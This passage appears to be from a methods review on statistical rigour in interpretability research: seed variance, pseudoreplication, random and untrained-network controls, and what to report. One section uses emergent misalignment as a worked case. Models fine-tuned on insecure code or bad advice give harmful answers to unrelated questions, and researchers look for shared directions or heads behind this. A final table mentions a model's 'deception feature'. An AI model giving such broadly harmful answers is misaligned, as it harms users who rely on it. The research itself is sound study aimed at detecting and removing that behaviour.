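Treating test inputs as separate models is the most common way to get an error bar that is far too small. Five runs tested on 10,000 sentences each give 50,000 answers per dataset. A test that treats these answers as independent would put the probe gap at about 16 standard errors instead of 2.1. Krishnamachari calls this mistake *pseudoreplication* and recommends summarising each run with one number, then calculating the error bar from those numbers, which gives a sample size of five here.

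Comparing pairs of runs causes a similar problem. Nine runs give 36 pairwise distances, but each run appears in eight of them. If one run is unusual, all eight of its distances may be large. In the extreme case, where each distance is the sum of how unusual the two runs are, treating the 36 distances as independent gives a standard error for the mean distance that is about a third of the correct value.

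The solution is to resample the runs and recalculate the distances each time, leaving out any run paired with itself. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* does this with images, drawing each bootstrap sample from its 720 images rather than from the 258,840 pairs they form.

To test the excess distance between two recipes, a team can repeatedly shuffle the recipe labels among the runs, recalculate the excess each time, and count how often the shuffled excess is at least as large as the real one. The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of ways to split the runs into two equal groups. Five runs of each recipe can be split in 126 ways, which gives a minimum of 1/126, or about 0.008. Three runs of each can be split in only ten ways, which raises the minimum to 0.1.

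The same kind of limit applies to paired runs. If a treatment has no effect, each of five differences is equally likely to be positive or negative, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sign patterns. Even if all five runs improve, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, because the all-positive and all-negative patterns both count as equally extreme. Mahmood and colleagues note this limit for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common test for paired data, and rely on their bootstrap instead. A one-sided test with five pairs or a two-sided test with six can reach 0.031, still far above the p-value in the BERT example, which was below 0.001. A paired t-test can give a smaller p-value from five runs, but only by assuming that the differences follow a bell curve, and five runs are too few to check that.

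Pairing helps only if the partners share something that affects the result. The models treated for gender bias shared their whole pre-training with their partners. Giving models A and B the same training seed would help much less, as explained earlier. If the partners' scores are uncorrelated, pairing makes the test weaker because it raises the critical value, which for a t-test is 2.78 with five pairs and 2.31 with two separate groups of five.

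When the runs form two clusters, as with some of the behavioural scores described earlier, the usual error bar is as misleading as the mean. If eight of ten runs score 100% and two score 0%, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 50% to 110%, even though no score can exceed 100%. A 95% interval designed for the share of successful runs goes from 44% to 97%. Comparing such shares takes many runs. If eight of ten runs succeed with one recipe and four of ten with another, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.17.

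Testing many layers or features makes false positives likely. If a team tests 24 layers at the 5% level and the tests are independent, it has a 71% chance of at least one false positive. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so here each layer would need a p-value below about 0.002. The team can instead choose one layer to test before looking at the results.

Even a single test can find a difference between two learning algorithms that perform the same. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two such algorithms using five seeds for each. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.031, and a bootstrap interval also excluded zero.

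### Benchmarks that pick a different winner each time

Researchers also use scores to choose between tools, and the choice can depend on the seed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the scores in SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). He trained four versions of one type of SAE on the same layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, changing one setting between versions and using three seeds for each. The language model stayed the same, so these are analysis seeds.

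The same SAE version came out best with all three seeds on only nine of the 34 scores. On sixteen scores, two different versions came out best across the three seeds, and on the other nine, a different version came out best with each seed. A researcher who trained each version once could therefore have recommended a different SAE depending on the seed.

These results are still better than chance. If every winner were random, we would expect about two of the 34 scores to have the same winner across all three seeds and about 13 to have three different winners. The scores aren't independent, so this comparison is only a rough guide. Chanin doesn't treat the nine scores with three different winners as strong evidence on their own, and relies more on how much of each score's variance came from the SAE version. By this measure, only seven of the 34 scores clearly distinguished between versions,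 and four of those seven measure basic properties, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations. For one common probing score, the version accounted for 5% of the variance, the seed for 71% and changes between checkpoints for the remaining 24%.

A consistent score can also be wrong. One of the nine scores that always gave the same winner gets worse the longer an SAE trains, so it is unlikely to be a good measure of quality. Three seeds is the minimum Chanin considers enough to estimate these shares, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

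The four versions were deliberately similar. In a separate comparison of SAEs that differed much more, those that did better on one score generally did better on the others. The average correlation between the scores' rankings was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar versions. Benchmarks like these can identify large improvements but not the small ones that researchers often report.

Chanin also ran each benchmark five times on one finished SAE to see how much the scores vary when nothing but the benchmark's own seed changes. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, he calculated the smallest difference between two single scores that would be significant:

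smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s

For the same probing score, s was 0.009 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.035. The formula also works for training seeds. If the probe team had five runs of A with a standard deviation of 0.03 and only one run of B, it could use the formula as a rough guide to whether B differs from any single run of A. The difference would have to be about 0.12, three times the gap the team found.

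### When the inputs matter more than the seed

Some studies would gain little from more seeds. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* compares image networks with human brain scans and finds that untrained networks lead by 0.031 in an early visual area. Resampling the images gives this lead an interval of 0.019 to 0.043, or a standard error of about 0.006. The standard deviation between seeds is at most 0.006, so with five runs of each type, seeds contribute a standard error of at most 0.004. Training hundreds more networks could remove only this smaller source of error.

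Reveron-Fonseca found a similar limit for claims about new maps. Estimating the gap between the two agents to within 5 points would take 21 seeds for the original 64 maps and 178 for maps in general. No number of seeds would be enough to estimate the average score of the agent without memory that precisely for maps in general, because 64 maps are too few. The probe team would face the same problem if it had only 60 test sentences, or thousands of sentences built from a few templates.

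The brain-scan result also depended on choices that neither kind of resampling covers. In a later analysis of similar networks, described in a revision note, the untrained networks led by 0.030 (interval 0.018 to 0.042). After each unit's activations were put on a common scale, the trained networks led by 0.011 (interval 0.005 to 0.017). Both intervals exclude zero, but they support opposite conclusions. The untrained networks' lead also disappeared when the test images were shrunk to the size used in training. A team should therefore repeat its main comparison with other reasonable ways of processing the activations.

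### Is it fair to vary only the seed?

Everything so far assumes that runs of a recipe differ only in their random draws. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) argues that comparing systems this way is risky. Bethard recommends that researchers who want to compare the best model each architecture can produce tune the seed as they would the learning rate, since most seeds give worse models. For comparing architectures in general, researchers should vary all the settings, because changing only the seed covers a small and biased part of what each architecture can produce. Of 85 language-processing papers that Bethard reviewed, 24 compared systems by varying only the seed, and another 24 used a single fixed seed.

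Reveron-Fonseca's learning-rate results show how serious the second problem can be. One agent, which could see its last four views of the map, had an average success rate over training of 0.31 at the default learning rate and 0.42 at a lower one. Another agent did best at the default. Comparing both at the default would have understated what the first agent could achieve by 0.11, and running more seeds would have made the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

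But this objection doesn't apply to every comparison. A recipe, as defined here, includes its settings, so new seeds produce exactly the models we need to tell whether dataset A gives a higher probe accuracy than dataset B *with these settings*. In a footnote, Bethard accepts a similar case, varying only the seed when there is nothing else to vary. The team is wrong only if it then claims that dataset A is better whatever the settings.

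Tuning the seed would be a bad idea for a representation statistic. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of ten runs averages 0.046 above the mean, more than the gap between A and B. A team that reported the best of ten runs of A and a single run of B could find a gap of 0.046 even if the two datasets were identical. Tuning also achieves little when differences between runs are mostly test-set noise, as Jordan found for the smaller BERT model.

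A comparison across many seeds can also establish a gap without explaining it. In Reveron-Fonseca's main experiment, the agent with memory led the agent without memory by 25 points and was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds, with a tie on the other. It was also nearly four times larger, and it could use its memory to keep track of time, which mattered because each game had a time limit. In a second experiment, an agent without memory that was the same size and could see a clock came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory on new maps. Most of the gap came from knowing the time, which more seeds could not have revealed because every run of the original comparison had the same confound.

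The probe team could extend its claim beyond one group of settings without necessarily needing many more runs. It could choose ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings in advance, then train one model on each dataset with each combination, using a new seed every time. The differences within the ten pairs would include variation from both seeds and settings, so they would probably vary more than differences from seeds alone. The team might therefore need more than ten pairs to detect the same gap.

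## Drawing conclusions when only one trained model exists

Most teams that study a large language model have one set of weights and no way to train a second. Suppose the team studying grammatical number has only model A and can't afford to train it again. The team can still test its claim by intervening on A, repeat the stages of the work that need less compute, and check whether the claim holds in small models that others have trained many times.

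### Confirming a claim about one model

The simplest step is to limit the claim to the model that was trained. The team can support "Model A encodes grammatical number" without a second training run, and an intervention can strengthen the claim by testing whether A uses that information, which the probe's accuracy alone can't show. The team could remove the probe's direction from A's activations while the model reads "The keys to the cabinet", then check whether it starts to prefer "is" over "are". If it does, A uses that direction to choose verb forms, at least in sentences like the ones tested.

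If the intervention changes nothing, the direction may still matter, because a network can contain several pathways that are each enough to produce a behaviour. When researchers disable one, another takes over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, calls this overdetermination. It also means that a successful intervention would show that A uses the direction, but A might use others too.

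Removing any part of a network can also do general damage. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) removed four induction heads from OLMoE, an open language model, and the model's accuracy at continuing repeated sequences fell from 4.8% to zero. Removing four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.3%, so most of the drop wasn't specific to the chosen heads. Xu attributes this to the many other heads in these layers that help with the task.

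### Repeating the cheap stages

A team can refit a probe dozens of times with little compute, and can often train a few SAE dictionaries. New analysis seeds and new test sentences can strengthen the claim about A, but they don't show that it holds for other models.

Fine-tuning can take little compute even when pre-training takes a lot. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned open models with up to 671 billion parameters, using two seeds for each. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's own weights and trains small matrices added to them, and each run took only about 40 steps. If five fine-tunes of one pre-trained model with different seeds all change its representations in the same way, researchers can conclude that this fine-tuning has that effect on that model. Another pre-trained model might respond differently.

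### Testing the claim on small models

The team can also run its whole analysis on a public suite such as PolyPythias. This is the only one of the three steps that provides evidence about new pre-training runs, and it can rule out a claim that seemed well supported in one model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds to recall a code word mentioned earlier in a text. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers hardly changed it. In the other five runs, the same method identified heads in the last three layers, so a researcher who had only the exceptional run could have concluded that such models use the first layer to recall the word.

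Carrying a result from small models to a large one requires several assumptions:

- The small models have the behaviour or property at all.
- Their training recipe resembles the large model's in the ways that matter.
- The statistic means the same thing at both sizes.
- The spread between seeds doesn't grow with size.

The last assumption can fail. Earlier evidence showed that larger language models trained from different seeds make more similar predictions, but that fine-tuned copies of BERT-Large differed in quality far more than copies of BERT-Base. The team should therefore measure the spread at several model sizes and look for a trend.

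If the spread is steady, it gives a provisional yardstick. Suppose the probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.03 across ten small runs. For a comparison of two large models, each trained once, the smallest reliable difference would be

2.26 × √2 × 0.03 = 0.096

where 2.26 is the critical value for a standard deviation estimated from ten runs. The gap of 0.04 between models A and B is well short of this. A gap of 0.15 would pass, but only if the large models vary no more than the small ones.

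Small models may also lack the behaviour being studied. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models to write insecure code and tested whether they became harmful in other ways. The effect appeared with both seeds only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, so a study of small models could have missed it.

### Why checkpoints and fine-tuned copies are not extra runs

A large model often comes with many checkpoints, all from one training run with the same initial weights and data order. Biderman and colleagues describe models as snapshots of a process that unfolds over time. In those terms, ten checkpoints are ten snapshots of one process, not ten repeated runs. If the run encodes number unusually well at step 130,000, it probably still does at step 140,000.

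If r is the correlation between any two checkpoints' deviations from the recipe's average, n checkpoints carry as much information about that average as this many independent runs:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten checkpoints with a pairwise correlation of 0.9 have an effective sample size of about 1.1. Adding more checkpoints cannot raise it above 1/r, where r is the correlation, and this limit is also about 1.1.

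Checkpoints are still useful for questions about the run itself. A finding that comes and goes late in training is a poor description even of the one model studied, and the leading head for subject-verb agreement changed during training in most Pythia runs. Biderman and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's own intermediate checkpoints predict what it will have memorised by the end of training better than smaller, fully trained models do. A checkpoint can therefore help predict how its own run will develop even if it is a poor guide to what another seed would produce.

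Fine-tuned copies of one base model have a similar problem. If base models vary with a standard deviation of σ_base, and fine-tuning adds further variation of σ_tune, the average of k copies of one base has a standard error of

√(σ²_base + σ²_tune / k)

as an estimate of what the whole recipe produces. With values of 0.03 and 0.01, one copy gives 0.032 and twenty copies give 0.030. The first term shrinks only when someone pre-trains another base.

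Two fine-tuned copies of a model can give bad answers to the same questions partly because they started from the same base model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on harmful data from narrow fields and scored their answers to a wide range of questions. The models' activations on those questions before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in the scores.

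### Plausible findings in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for testing many places at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. Probes, SAEs and circuit-finding methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. For instance, Gerasimov and colleagues fitted SAEs to an untrained GPT-2, and many of the SAE features had high explanation scores.

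The remedy is to run the same analysis on B untrained copies of the network, each with new random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of untrained copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT with 100 untrained copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they were not significantly better than probes of the untrained copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

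Probes can do well on untrained networks because random weights scramble a sentence without erasing it. A probe can still detect that a review contains "terrible", and it can often guess a word's part of speech from the word itself, since many words usually have only one. If a probe scores no higher on the trained model than on an untrained one, its score is no evidence that training put the information there, though the trained model may still contain it.

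What a comparison with random models tests depends on which parts are randomised. In a third test, the researchers probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of named places. They kept the trained token embeddings, the input vectors for each token, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers but rose slightly through the trained ones. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies.

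The comparison with untrained copies is strong evidence that this Pythia model's layers learned something about geography. But the standard deviation comes from the untrained copies, and the comparison includes only one trained model. A second Pythia trained from a new seed might score noticeably higher or lower, and we can't tell from this test by how much.

Other controls take even less compute. Fitting the probe to shuffled labels shows how well it can do by memorising. Randomly rotating the activations tests whether a finding depends on individual neurons, as in the search for universal neurons. This rotation does not work as a control for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its direction to match.

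### Controls need repeats too

A single random control can mislead because its result depends on the draw. In Pythia 1B, Xu removed 11 heads that attend in the way induction heads do, and accuracy on repeated sequences fell from 4.05% to zero. When Xu instead removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers as a control, accuracy rose to 36.05%, nearly nine times that of the intact model.

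One possible explanation for a result like this is that the random heads had been suppressing the behaviour. Xu ran three more experiments to look for an explanation, found none, and then repeated the control with eight new seeds in each of three models.

| Model | Intact accuracy | First control | Average of eight more | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
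| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

The first control was typical for OLMo and extreme for Pythia, but nobody could have known that from one draw. Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control's effect is large or in an unexpected direction. If researchers apply that rule only after a surprise, they won't check an unusual draw that looks reasonable. All nine Pythia controls left accuracy above zero, so the chosen heads still differ from the controls, but nine controls can't give a p-value below 0.1.

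The control also has to match the intervention. In one of Xu's other small runs, removing the heads the method selected in the last two layers lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing four first-layer heads, chosen because they mattered in a different run, lowered it to 25%. Xu concludes that both runs use those four heads. But the random control heads came from the last two layers, so the control doesn't test whether removing any four first-layer heads would have lowered accuracy as much. Since head numbers have no shared meaning across runs, that explanation seems at least as likely as Xu's.

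Untrained networks can vary even more. *Neural Expansion* (2026) uses a measure called ray coverage to study how image classifiers generalise. For each test image, the researchers draw a straight line from each training image of the predicted class to the test image, then calculate the share of lines along which the network's prediction never changes. Simple networks trained on handwritten digits from five seeds scored between 88.8% and 89.0%. Before training, such networks scored from 13% to 99.96%.

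Training could seem to raise coverage by 76 points or lower it by 11, depending on which untrained network is used for comparison. A network that gives nearly every image the same label will score close to 100%, which may explain the highest values. In a second type of network, one seed already scored 95.5% before training, and its change after training was not significant.

The range among the untrained networks was more than 400 times as wide as the range among the trained ones. Untrained copies take little compute to create, but they can't replace the trained runs a team lacks, because the two groups may vary by very different amounts.

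### Emergent misalignment as a worked case

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Several teams have looked for an internal direction behind it, usually by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless answers from its average activations on harmful ones. If the same direction appeared in every such model, developers could monitor or remove it.

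The seed affects the behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had a separate model score their answers for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored. The other seven models showed no effect with either seed.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
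| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Three of the 12 models were significantly misaligned with one seed but not the other. That count overstates the inconsistency, because a value of 0.99 was not significant for Llama while 1.02 was significant for Qwen3-235B. Effect sizes are more informative. The effect in Llama was twice as large with one seed as with the other, while the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1 was large with both. The timing of misalignment also varied. The last checkpoint of Qwen3-235B before misalignment appeared was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a comparison at step 20 could have found only one run misaligned.

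Most evidence about the direction comes from changing the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between directions from different datasets. The paper then compares a wider range of datasets, using fine-tuned copies of one Olmo model and one Qwen model.

| Base model | Datasets compared | Average similarity |
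|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and odd preferences written as code | −0.12 |

The directions agree only when the datasets have a similar format. An intervention on the Olmo model trained on medical advice supports this. The model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Given Xu's experience with Pythia, it would be worth removing several random directions too, to see how unusual a rise of that size is.

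Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the same attention heads are responsible for emergent misalignment in different models. They fine-tuned one small Qwen model on medical, financial and sports advice, once each. Out of 368 heads, three ranked in the top five in all three resulting models. They could compare heads by number because the models started from the same weights.

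Replacing each model's top five heads with the base model's versions reduced misaligned answers on nine test questions from 39% to 23%, from 51% to 13% and from 42% to 11%. In each model, this reduced misaligned answers more than replacing any of ten random sets of heads did. The shared heads therefore matter in these three models, but the models may share them because they started from the same base model.

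None of these comparisons of directions and heads isolates the effect of the seed. If two fine-tunes on different data used different seeds, a similarity of 0.77 between their directions suggests that changing the seed alone doesn't make the direction random. If they used the same seed, the added LoRA matrices may have started with the same values, which could make the directions more similar. A similarity near zero is also ambiguous, because it could reflect the difference in data or a noisy estimate from a model that gave few misaligned answers. Splitting each model's answers in half and calculating a direction from each half would test for noise.

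To separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the data, a team could fine-tune one base model on three datasets, with five seeds for each. If directions from the same dataset have an average similarity of 0.95 and directions from different datasets average 0.77, the data matters. If both averages are 0.77, the seed is enough to explain the difference between datasets. Extending a claim beyond this base model would require repeating the experiment on base models pre-trained from other seeds.

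Schreiber and Goldstein's pairs of runs show how a new seed can change a model's behaviour when the data stays the same. Zhang and colleagues also kept the data fixed but varied the learning-rate schedule. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, and no schedule gave a meaningfully better-aligned model at a similar training loss. Alignment therefore seems insensitive to the schedule for that base model and dataset, though a new seed might still change it.

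Training with more seeds doesn't reveal every error. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further harmful training didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Every seed would have reproduced the mistake, because every run would have used the same mismatched data.

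The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that in the experiment where the effect was first reported, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% were misaligned on 48 questions fixed in advance. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. Two fine-tuned models with the same score might therefore have little in common internally.

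### What to report

A reader should be able to tell from a paper how far its result extends. The following items are enough for most studies of one model:

1. The exact model and checkpoint, and whether the claim is about this model, about fine-tuning this base, or about the whole recipe.
2. The number of independent pre-training runs, which is often one. Give the numbers of fine-tunes, checkpoints and tool fits separately.
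3. What each seed controlled, and whether any models or tools shared one.
4. The range of results across analysis seeds and samples of inputs.
5. The effect of an intervention, with the result of every matched random control.
6. What the untrained comparison randomised, how many copies it used, and the range of their scores.
7. Any test on small models, with their sizes, the spread between seeds, and the reasons for expecting the large model to behave alike.
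8. Which layers, thresholds, questions and checkpoints the researchers chose after seeing results.

The table gives three conclusions, each worded first too strongly and then in a form the evidence could support. The first two are invented, and the third is based on Haseeb and Tahir's experiment.

| Too strong | Supported |
|---|---|
| Training on dataset A makes language models encode grammatical number better than training on dataset B. | A probe scored 0.81 on the one model trained on A and 0.77 on the one trained on B. Similar small models vary by about 0.03 between seeds, so the gap may have nothing to do with the data. |
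| Safety training removed the model's deception feature. | All five dictionaries fitted to the model before safety training had a feature that activated on the test set of false statements, and none of the five fitted afterwards did. This compares one model before and after one round of training. Other runs of the same safety training might keep the feature. |
| Emergently misaligned models share a circuit. | Three fine-tunes of one Qwen model, each on a different kind of bad advice, had three of their top five heads in common. Replacing each model's top five reduced misaligned answers on nine questions more than any of ten random replacements did. Other seeds and other base models remain untested. |
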